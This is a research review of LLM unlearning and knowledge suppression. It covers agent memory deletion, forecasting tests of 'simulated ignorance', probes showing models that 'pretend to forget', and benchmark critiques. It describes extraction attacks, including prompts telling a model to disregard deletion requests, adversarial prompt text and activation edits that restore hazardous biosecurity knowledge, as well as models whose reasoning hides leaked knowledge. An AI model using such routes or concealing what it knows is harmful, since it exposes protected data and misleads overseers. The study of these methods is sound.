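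The systems also scored low on individual questions. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, they correctly withheld between 8.5% and 37.9% of the facts they had been asked to forget when questioned about them directly. This was mainly because most of the systems cannot delete a memory during a conversation. One of them stores the request to forget as another message, beside the fact it was supposed to remove.

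Success also depended on the type of request. Replacing an old fact with a new one worked at least 61.9% of the time on the two stronger underlying models. But the old fact often remained in the store, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. The hardest requests were to forget a whole category, such as all financial information, or everything from a certain period. Like a knowledge cutoff, these requests don't list the facts to forget, so the system has to work out which entries they cover.

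Different systems failed on different questions. The model that had the whole conversation in its prompt relied entirely on following the user's request to delete the fact. When that model was GPT-5.6-Luna, it resisted 9.7% of questions that told it to disregard earlier deletion requests, compared with 36.4% of yes-or-no questions that guessed the fact. Mem0, a memory system that usually kept the fact in its store, did worst on questions that asked for the fact indirectly, resisting 2.4% of them.

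Systems that withheld more of the facts they were asked to withhold sometimes did so by also withholding unrelated ones. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced GPT-5.6-Luna as the model with the whole conversation in its prompt, the share of facts withheld as requested doubled from 26.8% to 53.6%. The score on unrelated facts fell from 73.3% to 46.0%, mostly because DeepSeek gave the blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

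Xie, Wang and colleagues deliberately left the agents to delete memory entries themselves. A product could instead add a delete button that erases an entry and every copy of it. The agent could then no longer reveal the fact it recorded from its memory, however a user asked.

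## Does suppressed knowledge still shape the answers?

Unlike deleting an entry from an agent's memory store, giving a model an instruction doesn't erase what it learned in training. A forbidden fact may therefore influence the model's answers even if the model never states it. Forecasting is a good way to detect this, because a model that learned the outcomes in training will be right too often.

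This question matters for testing how well models forecast. Testing on future events can take months or years, while testing on past events introduces look-ahead bias if the model already knows the outcomes. Newer models tend to have later training cutoffs, which leaves fewer past events that they can't know about. An instruction to ignore everything after a certain date would make older events usable again, if it worked.

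*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Zehan Li and colleagues, tested whether it does. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The questions fell into two groups:

- For 201 earlier questions, the outcome came before any of the models' training cutoffs, the first of which was in April 2024. Every model could have read the answer, so it had to simulate ignorance.
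- For 276 later questions, the outcome came after all the cutoffs, the last of which was in January 2025. The models' ignorance was real.

These counts add up to 477, the number in the paper's abstract, though its description of the data gives 470. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the three forecasts. If the instruction worked and the two groups were equally difficult, the models would forecast both equally well.

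### The Brier score

The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Four forecasts from the paper, all by Gemini models with the instruction, show how it works:

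| Question | Group | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia and Ukraine have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024? | Earlier | 4% | No | (0.04 − 0)² = 0.002 |
| Will any new country join NATO in 2023? | Earlier | 100% | Yes | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| Will Israel and Lebanon have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025? | Later | 45% | Yes | (0.45 − 1)² = 0.303 |
| Will a country sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025? | Later | 67% | No | (0.67 − 0)² = 0.449 |

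The gap between simulated and real ignorance is the average score on the later questions minus the average on the earlier ones. For these four forecasts, it is 0.376 − 0.001 = 0.375. A gap near zero would suggest that the instruction worked.

The NATO forecast clearly leaked, because the model's reasoning mentioned that Turkey and Hungary had ratified the new membership, which they did in 2023. The Ukraine forecast is harder to judge, because the model reasoned that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, which a good forecaster could also have said in January 2023. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu argue that once a model has seen the real outcome, any forecast it makes could come from either skill or memory. This kind of leakage can therefore be detected only by comparing many forecasts.

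### What the instruction removed

Without the instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions, compared with 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap and left 52%. The gaps that the researchers report with the instruction average about 0.07, which puts the score on the earlier questions at roughly 0.17. (One table in the paper labels 0.11 as the score under simulated ignorance, but that would mean the instruction had no effect.)

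A forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 67% would score 0.11, compared with 0.17 at 59% and 0.24 at 51%. So when the models really didn't know the outcomes, they did hardly better than someone who answers 50% every time.

The instruction worked much better on some subjects than on others. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Zehan Li and colleagues suggest that models memorise wars and elections more thoroughly because they receive so much coverage. They didn't measure coverage, but the explanation fits ClashEval's earlier finding that models are least likely to change the answers they are most confident in.

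They also asked the models to reason step by step. Without a cutoff instruction, this made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. They argue that a model answering directly can recall the outcome, and that writing out an argument disrupts this recall. With the instruction, step-by-step reasoning changed little, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the models they classed as non-reasoning and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models.

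The forecasts were still too accurate, but an operator would not have discovered the problem by reading the models' reasoning. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff and found none in more than 98% of cases. People who checked 36 of the examples agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them.

### Are the later questions harder?

If the later questions were harder, the models would do worse on them even with an instruction that worked perfectly. To check this, Zehan Li and colleagues looked at forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' remaining gap of about 0.07.

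But people could read the latest news before making each forecast, while a model that follows the instruction has to make every forecast as if it were January 2023. The earlier questions had outcomes less than 16 months after that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably forecast the nearer events better, and the human forecasts can't rule this out.

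A comparison of two models on the same questions avoids this problem. The questions had outcomes in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's:

| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated training cutoff | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Brier score on the late-2024 questions | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Brier score on questions neither could know | 0.21 | 0.23 |

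Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference between 0.204 and 0.136. DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't generally the better forecaster either, since it did slightly worse when neither model could know the outcome.

The models differ in more than their cutoffs, although the paper calls the cutoff the only variable. They come from different companies and were trained on different data, and the paper classes GPT-5.1 as a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.2 as a non-reasoning one. They may also differ in how readily they give extreme probabilities. This is only one pair of models, and the paper doesn't give the number of late-2024 questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The cutoffs are also uncertain. The paper lists DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026)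 warns that a developer's stated cutoff is not independent verification.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have done better because its training data included more of the news leading up to the outcomes, even if it didn't include the outcomes themselves. Someone who had followed the talks between Israel and Lebanon until late November 2024 could forecast a ceasefire better than someone who stopped reading in September. This makes little difference when judging the instruction, because the instruction ruled out the news from autumn 2024 as well as the outcomes.

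The researchers also plotted these two models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out that a decline after the cutoff can't by itself show memorisation, because the world also changes. Two declines at different times are better evidence, since harder questions should have affected both models at once.

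One example question, about the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, doesn't fit the researchers' own definition of a later question. The ceasefire began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff they list for the Gemini model that answered it. The model's reasoning also cited a report from 25 November 2024, which the instruction should have ruled out. If other questions have the same problem, some of what the researchers counted as real ignorance wasn't, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

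### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) avoid comparing different questions by giving a model the same economic figures twice and changing only the dates. In one example, the model is told both times to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except three figures: an interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. One prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, when these were the real figures for the United States. The other gives it as 15 February 2030. The model then forecasts the interest rate a year ahead.

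If a model used nothing it learned about the years after 2002, its forecasts for 2005 and 2030 should have the same distribution, although individual forecasts would vary by chance from one attempt to the next.

Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed on all three measures, even after a strict correction for many comparisons. The two sets of forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

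Leaked knowledge can look like ordinary economic reasoning. In November 2008, interest rates were 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. The models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation when the date was in 2030. Kimi-K2 openly mentioned financial stress and interest-rate cuts from after the November 2005 cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1 often mentioned nothing forbidden and sensibly argued that low interest rates pointed to a weak economy. In those cases, the leak was apparent only because the model drew a different conclusion from the same figures when the date was 2030.

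A model could also react to the date itself, for reasons unrelated to suppressed knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the cutoff close to the models' release, which left almost nothing to suppress, and comparing forecasts for different dates up to 2035. The differences were mostly much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but large differences remained when both versions used the same month. A model might also mistake "today" for its cutoff, so the economists ran a second test in which the real date and the cutoff were the same. All three models failed that test too.

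This supports the main conclusion of *Simulated Ignorance Fails* without relying on its division into earlier and later questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found that models told to respect a historical cutoff still recalled economic data accurately.

### Why reasoning models do better on one test and worse on another

The three reasoning models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* had a larger gap than the other six under the cutoff instruction (0.086 against 0.064). Their written reasoning was also more logically consistent (99.4% against 96.7%) and slightly freer of forbidden references (98.8% against 98.2%). Yet when Gao and colleagues tested models on counterfactual questions, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics for a model with a 2018 cutoff, reasoning models did far better than others. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things.

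Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the model changed its answer, whereas Zehan Li and colleagues measured how close its forecast was to the truth. Suppose an event happened, but someone who didn't know that would have given it a probability of 20%. The instruction lowers a model's forecast from 99% to 45%. Gao and colleagues would count this as a success, because a model forced to choose between yes and no would now choose no. But its Brier score, where lower is more accurate, is 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the person who didn't know, so the model still benefits from knowing the outcome.

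The tasks also differ. Under the cutoff, the Olympics question has a definite answer, 2020, and reasoning helps a model work back to it. A forecasting question usually has no such answer, so the model has to estimate how likely the event looked in January 2023. Its suppressed knowledge can affect which arguments it produces and how much weight it gives them.

Zehan Li and colleagues suggest that training adds to the problem, because developers reward reasoning models both for following instructions and for reaching correct answers. A model that has memorized an outcome and is told to ignore it may learn to write an acceptable argument that still leads to that outcome. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

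Step-by-step reasoning can help or hurt the same model, depending on the task. Asai and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.3-70B to think step by step lowered its success rate on counterfactual questions but raised it from 72.0% to 82.2% when the model had to deny events after its cutoff.

The larger gap also doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at following the instruction, since they may remember more outcomes and so have more to suppress. The grouping is questionable because the six "non-reasoning" models include two gpt-oss models that OpenAI trained to reason. The evidence that reasoning doesn't remove leakage is much stronger than the evidence that it makes leakage worse, which is weak because it rests on so few models and a difference of only 0.022.

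### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and converts the output of the last one into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues used it on their models that reply "forgot" when the prompt marks information for forgetting. The training minimises

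−Σ log *P*("forgot") − Σ log *P*(normal answer),

where the first sum covers questions about the marked information and the second covers other questions. On questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B learned to answer "forgot" 85% of the time when it should, and still answered 80% of the other questions correctly.

When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model answers "forgot" if the operator has marked "Paris" to be forgotten, and "Paris" if the operator has marked "Japan". In both cases, the logit lens shows "Paris" in the layers before the last. In the first case, "forgot" replaces it as the top prediction only in the final layer, at the very end of the prompt. Because the model keeps the right answer up to that layer, Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

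The averages support this less clearly than the example does. The internal answer score is apparently the share of layers in which the right answer ranked first. For Llama-2-7B with the best training method, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.34 across four tests, so some other word ranked first in most layers.

A low score doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone, though, because the logit lens can evidently miss knowledge that a model still contains. Another version of the method trained only the last layer, and its score was zero in seven of eight tests. This training left the earlier layers unchanged, so whatever they contained before was still there, although Takashiro and colleagues interpret the result as a more aggressive kind of forgetting.

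This experiment required fine-tuning, so it applies to prompt-only methods only by analogy. Training a model to produce one fixed word may create a switch in the last layer that an ordinary instruction wouldn't. In the same tests, none of the models ever answered "forgot" when given a plain instruction.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, offer a closer comparison with in-context unlearning (ICUL) because they put examples with wrong labels in the prompt and changed no weights. Up to a certain layer, models classified new texts about equally well whether the prompt's labels were right or wrong. After that layer, the wrong labels lowered accuracy. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. Switching off its later layers raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.7%.

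That recovers a little over a third of the lost accuracy, and two other models recovered much less. Halawi and colleagues also used mostly or entirely wrong labels on new texts, whereas ICUL changes the labels of particular training items. Still, their results suggest that a flipped label can override a model's answer late in processing without changing the answer reached in earlier layers.

More recently, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) directly instructed eight models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then used their internal activity to identify the option each model recognised as correct. The accuracy was 70% to 87%, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% for guessing. Adding the same internal signal to a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random signals, so the signal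 has some effect on answers. But a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it deliberately, so an instruction to answer as if it had never learned the fact might work differently.

Such readings also need careful controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a simple test based on ten features of the visible text matched or beat readings from inside the model for free-form answers. In that setting, an apparent sign of hidden knowledge may reflect clues in the answer itself.

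Telling a model not to mention a subject can also move its answers closer to that subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without an instruction not to mention a white bear. Across 17 subjects, the forbidden terms appeared in 10.0% of answers without the instruction and in none with it. Yet the answers with the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden subject. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The average shift was tiny (0.012 on a measure of similarity), but it was in the wrong direction for an operator who wants the model to write as if the subject had never come up.

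A customer with API-only access can't examine a model's layers, and Takashiro and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether closed models pretend to forget in the same way. The customer could still run a fake date test, which needs only two prompts and enough answers to compare. A failed test suggests that the instruction isn't working. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a pass is less informative, because a model could use the same forbidden knowledge with both prompts and give matching forecasts.

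## Do the tests measure forgetting or only a change in answers?

A fake date test can catch a forbidden fact influencing a forecast that never mentions it. Most unlearning benchmarks don't look for this kind of influence. They ask questions about the forget set and count how often the model answers correctly, and a low count can meet any of three standards:

- **Avoidance:** the system doesn't give the answer.
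- **Matching:** the system's outputs have the same distribution as a retrained model's.
- **Removal:** the information no longer affects anything the system does.

A system can meet one of these without meeting the others. For instance, a model so badly damaged that it only guesses may have lost the information, but it doesn't behave like a retrained model.

### One question, four answers

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a critique by some of the researchers who built the guardrail filters. It uses a TOFU question about which author was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. The answer to be forgotten is Nikolai Abilov. A model retrained without him gave no name, only a wrong guess that the author was renowned for historical fiction.

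The table compares these two answers with a refusal and a made-up author. "Overlap", one version of the ROUGE score, is the share of the reference answer's 23 words that the response repeats in the same order.

| Response | Overlap | Avoidance | Matching | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer, naming Abilov | 1.00 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
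| "The author is Timur Bekov, a Kazakh novelist." | 0.13 | Passes | Could pass once, but probably not repeatedly | Fails if the operator supplied the name |
| The retrained model's guess | 0.30 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The refusal gets a perfect score for avoidance, but of the three evasive answers, its overlap is furthest from the retrained model's 0.30. Retraining would not teach a model to refuse this question in particular. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal fails TOFU's criterion of matching the retrained model, though they find it unclear whether a made-up answer is better.

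The refusal also reveals that the system is withholding something. The question doesn't contain Abilov's name, so a user who knows that the filter searches for names can infer that the model's unseen answer named someone on the forget list. If the system also refuses every question that mentions Abilov but answers similar questions about other authors, the user can work out who it was.

The invented answer reveals less and could pass for a guess. But if a hundred users asked the question, a retrained model would probably give various names, while a model with a stored invented answer would keep naming Timur Bekov. LiRA-Forget tests more strictly whether a model matches a retrained one, by comparing its confidence with that of models that never saw the item.

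The retrained model passes the removal standard because of how it was trained, not because of what it wrote. An unlearned model could give the same guess about historical fiction and still have Abilov's name in its weights. An answer can therefore show that a system has failed the removal standard, but not that it has passed.

Even avoidance is harder to establish than most tests suggest. *SoK* points out that tests often record only the model's most likely output, although the forgotten answer may still have a high probability. If a model gives the forgotten answer 2% of the time, a single test will usually miss it, but asking 100 times gives an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

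### Why TOFU suits filters

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. When the sets are separate, any method that detects which set a question came from can score well.

TOFU makes this especially easy, because nearly every question and answer names its one author. In *Position*, the researchers improved their earlier name search by checking the question as well as the answer. The search then caught every question about the forgotten authors when there were 2 or 10 of them, and 99.7% when there were 20, with no false refusals. The only miss was a question and answer that used just a surname. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that in its extended version of TOFU, each chunk of text belongs entirely to either the forget set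 or the retain set.

Real topics are less clearly separated. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests whether a model can forget an event such as the Challenger disaster and still answer other questions about the space shuttle Challenger, its sister ship Columbia and other space missions. A filter that blocks any question or answer containing "Challenger" would wrongly block a question about the shuttle's first flight. It could also miss a question about which teacher died in a 1986 space launch, because neither the question nor the answer, Christa McAuliffe, has to contain the shuttle's name.

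The paper argues that a benchmark can't distinguish forgetting from suppression unless it marks this boundary in detail. A detailed boundary makes the test harder for a crude filter, but a filter that draws the boundary correctly could still pass even if the model retains the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) covers indirect knowledge more systematically. For each of 200 facts to forget, it collects related facts up to three links away in a database built from Wikipedia and other sources, since a model might use them to reconstruct the forgotten fact.

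Combining two TOFU questions in one prompt also causes problems. Thaker and colleagues joined the question about Abilov with one about Adwoa Ampomah, an author the model was supposed to remember. The retrained model guessed at the first and answered the second correctly. A model fine-tuned to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. With ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and then distorts the prompt's numerical form, the model answered both correctly.

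Across the whole test, combining questions substantially reduced both methods' accuracy on the retained authors, usually because they treated the entire prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent's accuracy fell much less, though it started lower. A filter such as ICCU, which replaces the whole answer, would probably remove the harmless half too. ALU edits the answer, so it might keep that half.

ECO did well on WMDP because its classifier had learned to rely on the word "college". The testing software put a heading with the subject's name before each question, and the headings for harmless questions often contained that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the headings, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing. They tested the first version of ECO, so later versions may not have this fault.

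They had a similar difficulty with their own classifier. When they trained it on the documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning, it did no better than chance on the test questions. It worked only after they trained it on half of the test questions. It then lowered biosecurity accuracy on the other half from 63.7% with no filter to 31.7%. An operator usually has documents to forget rather than a sample of the questions users will ask, so this test is easier than the real task.

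### Facts learned in pretraining

TOFU's facts are also unusual because the model learns them in a brief round of fine-tuning just before it has to forget them. *PULSE* (2025) points out that MUSE likewise tests only fine-tuned knowledge, whereas a real unlearning request may concern something the model learned in pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, directly compared the unlearning of real and invented faces and landmarks in models that process images as well as text. The models knew the real ones from pretraining, and the researchers added the invented ones by fine-tuning. They applied the same unlearning method, a refinement of gradient ascent, to both with the same settings. The models' accuracy collapsed within one pass through the data on invented subjects but declined much more slowly on real ones.

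Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference. An operator can undo fine-tuning by going back to the earlier weights, without losing anything the model knew before. No earlier version is available for pretrained knowledge, and under their assumptions, forgetting it must do some minimum damage to other knowledge, which increases with the amount of forgetting required. The first half of the argument is less useful for TOFU, because going back to the earlier weights would also delete the invented authors that the model is supposed to keep.

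Experiments on text support the same conclusion. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database. When they fine-tuned models on the facts to be forgotten before unlearning them, forgetting was smoother and the models retained 10–50% more of their other knowledge. Without that step, unlearning was unstable, and models tended to either relearn the facts or lose far too much knowledge.

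These experiments tested methods that change the weights, and their results may not apply to filters. A filter only has to recognise the question, wherever the model learned the answer. ICCU caught about 95% of WMDP questions, which test knowledge from pretraining. TOFU therefore probably makes weight-changing methods look better than they are because its facts are new to the model, and makes filters look better because its topics have clear boundaries. The source of the knowledge may matter more for prompts that supply false facts, since ClashEval found that models are less likely to follow a false document when they are confident in their own answer.

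Pretraining also makes it harder to choose what goes on the forget list. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that users usually can't see a model's pretraining data, so they can't tell what it has memorised. Their list may leave out facts the model has memorised and include facts it never learned. A prompt or filter based on that list would have the same gaps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) avoids part of the problem by choosing little-known events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, and checking that the model has learned about them before testing whether it can forget them.

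Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the facts either. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a model trained on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for models that process images, had not effectively stored their identities. An experiment can't show that a method removed something the model never learned. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning used to prepare models for TOFU and MUSE can also weaken their general abilities before unlearning begins, which makes it harder to measure the harm done by unlearning.

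### How surveys classify prompts and filters

Qiu and colleagues classify methods by when they intervene, and call changes to a model's input or output "inference-time unlearning", whether or not those changes remove any information. *SoK* classifies methods by what they are intended to do. It counts ICUL, retrieved confidentiality instructions, ALU and helper models that adjust logits as suppression, along with some methods that change the weights, such as training a model to refuse. Xu and colleagues caution that refusal alone doesn't establish removal and that ICUL's effect is specific to the setup in which researchers tested it.

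Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels:

| Level | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | The model doesn't give the information in response to ordinary prompts, but it may still be recoverable |
| Representation-level attenuation | The information is weaker inside the model, but partial recovery may be possible |
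| True forgetting | The model is equivalent to a retrained one, both in its outputs and internally |

Prompts and filters can achieve only behavioural suppression on this scale. Shankar and colleagues mainly review methods that change the weights, and conclude that none of those achieves true forgetting either.

Their definition of true forgetting requires both matching and removal, which makes it very hard to test on a commercial model. Qiu and colleagues note that outside auditors often can't get the training data needed to retrain a model. Without a retrained model, customers can still test whether a model avoids an answer, and a fake date test can expose some hidden influence.

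### Changing the weights often only suppresses too

*SoK* reviews considerable evidence that gradient ascent, which is meant to remove knowledge, mostly hides it. In one experiment, a model answered a full TOFU question incorrectly but gave the right answer when the prompt contained only part of the question. In another, researchers recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to prompts. Models can also recover forgotten information after a little further training on related but harmless data.

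One study examined the internal activity of an unlearned model. Questions about retained authors and about authors the model had never seen produced similar activity, but questions about forgotten authors formed a separate group. A model retrained without the forgotten authors' data would have no basis for distinguishing them from unseen authors. The unlearned model was apparently detecting the forbidden questions and responding to them differently, much as a filter does.

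A single phrase can disrupt the answers of a model trained with RMU, another weight-changing method. Thaker and colleagues took harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material RMU had trained the model to forget. The correct option remained, but the unlearned model's accuracy fell nearly to chance. The same change generally raised the original model's accuracy, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out.

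RMU also depended heavily on the form of the question in the test by Chew and colleagues. This table gives accuracy on one type of question about real subjects the models were supposed to forget:

| Model | Questions with an image | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.9% → 4.5% | 79.9% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.8% → 2.5% | 86.3% → 83.9% |

Testing only with images would suggest that the models had forgotten almost everything. Another method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, brought LLaVA's accuracy below 5% on both kinds of question. But it lowered accuracy on retained questions with images from 72.3% to 48.5%.

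Two further tests included a retrained model for comparison. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) took science questions that unlearned models got wrong and reordered the answer options. The models then answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for a retrained model, so some of the knowledge was still there. On a second set of questions, the figures were 9% and 7%, which gives little sign of hidden knowledge. *DUSK* (2025) tested whether models could forget facts found only in certain documents, but the models largely continued to answer questions about those facts.

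*SoK* describes attacks that adjust the numerical form of a prompt until the model produces a chosen answer. These attacks can make a model output facts it has never seen, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. Comparisons with a model that never learned the material are therefore important.

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, both from 2023, and *DUSK* used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Even Chew and colleagues, writing in October 2026, tested no model larger than that. Models released in 2026 appear mainly in tests of instructions, such as the role-played surveys by Lee and colleagues. There is no strong reason to expect scale to solve the problem, since *SoK* cites a study in which larger unlearned models were more vulnerable to attempts to extract the forgotten knowledge.

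### When suppression is enough

Shankar and colleagues match each kind of information to the weakest level of unlearning that they think gives meaningful protection. They consider behavioural suppression sufficient under ordinary conditions for copyrighted text, but they require weaker internal representations for memorised personal data and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge.

Copyright is the strongest case for filters, since a publisher may only want to stop a chatbot from reciting a novel. *SoK* argues more generally that suppression can be preferable to removal when it meets the practical need. But no filter can address a publisher's objection to the use of the novel in training.

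The requirement for hazardous knowledge is harder to apply. It makes sense if attackers can download the weights, because they can then run the model without the filter. Changing the weights gives them something to undo, though perhaps not much. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack that altered an unlearned model's internal activity and brought its score on WMDP's biosecurity questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. If the provider keeps the weights private, attackers have to get past the filter using text alone. A filter that rarely misses could then protect better than a weight change that fails when someone rewords the question.

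Avoiding the answer can be the wrong standard for personal data, even when the filter catches every relevant question, because a refusal that appears only for one person's name singles that person out. Someone who wants to be unknown to the model needs it to respond to their name as it would to a name it doesn't know.
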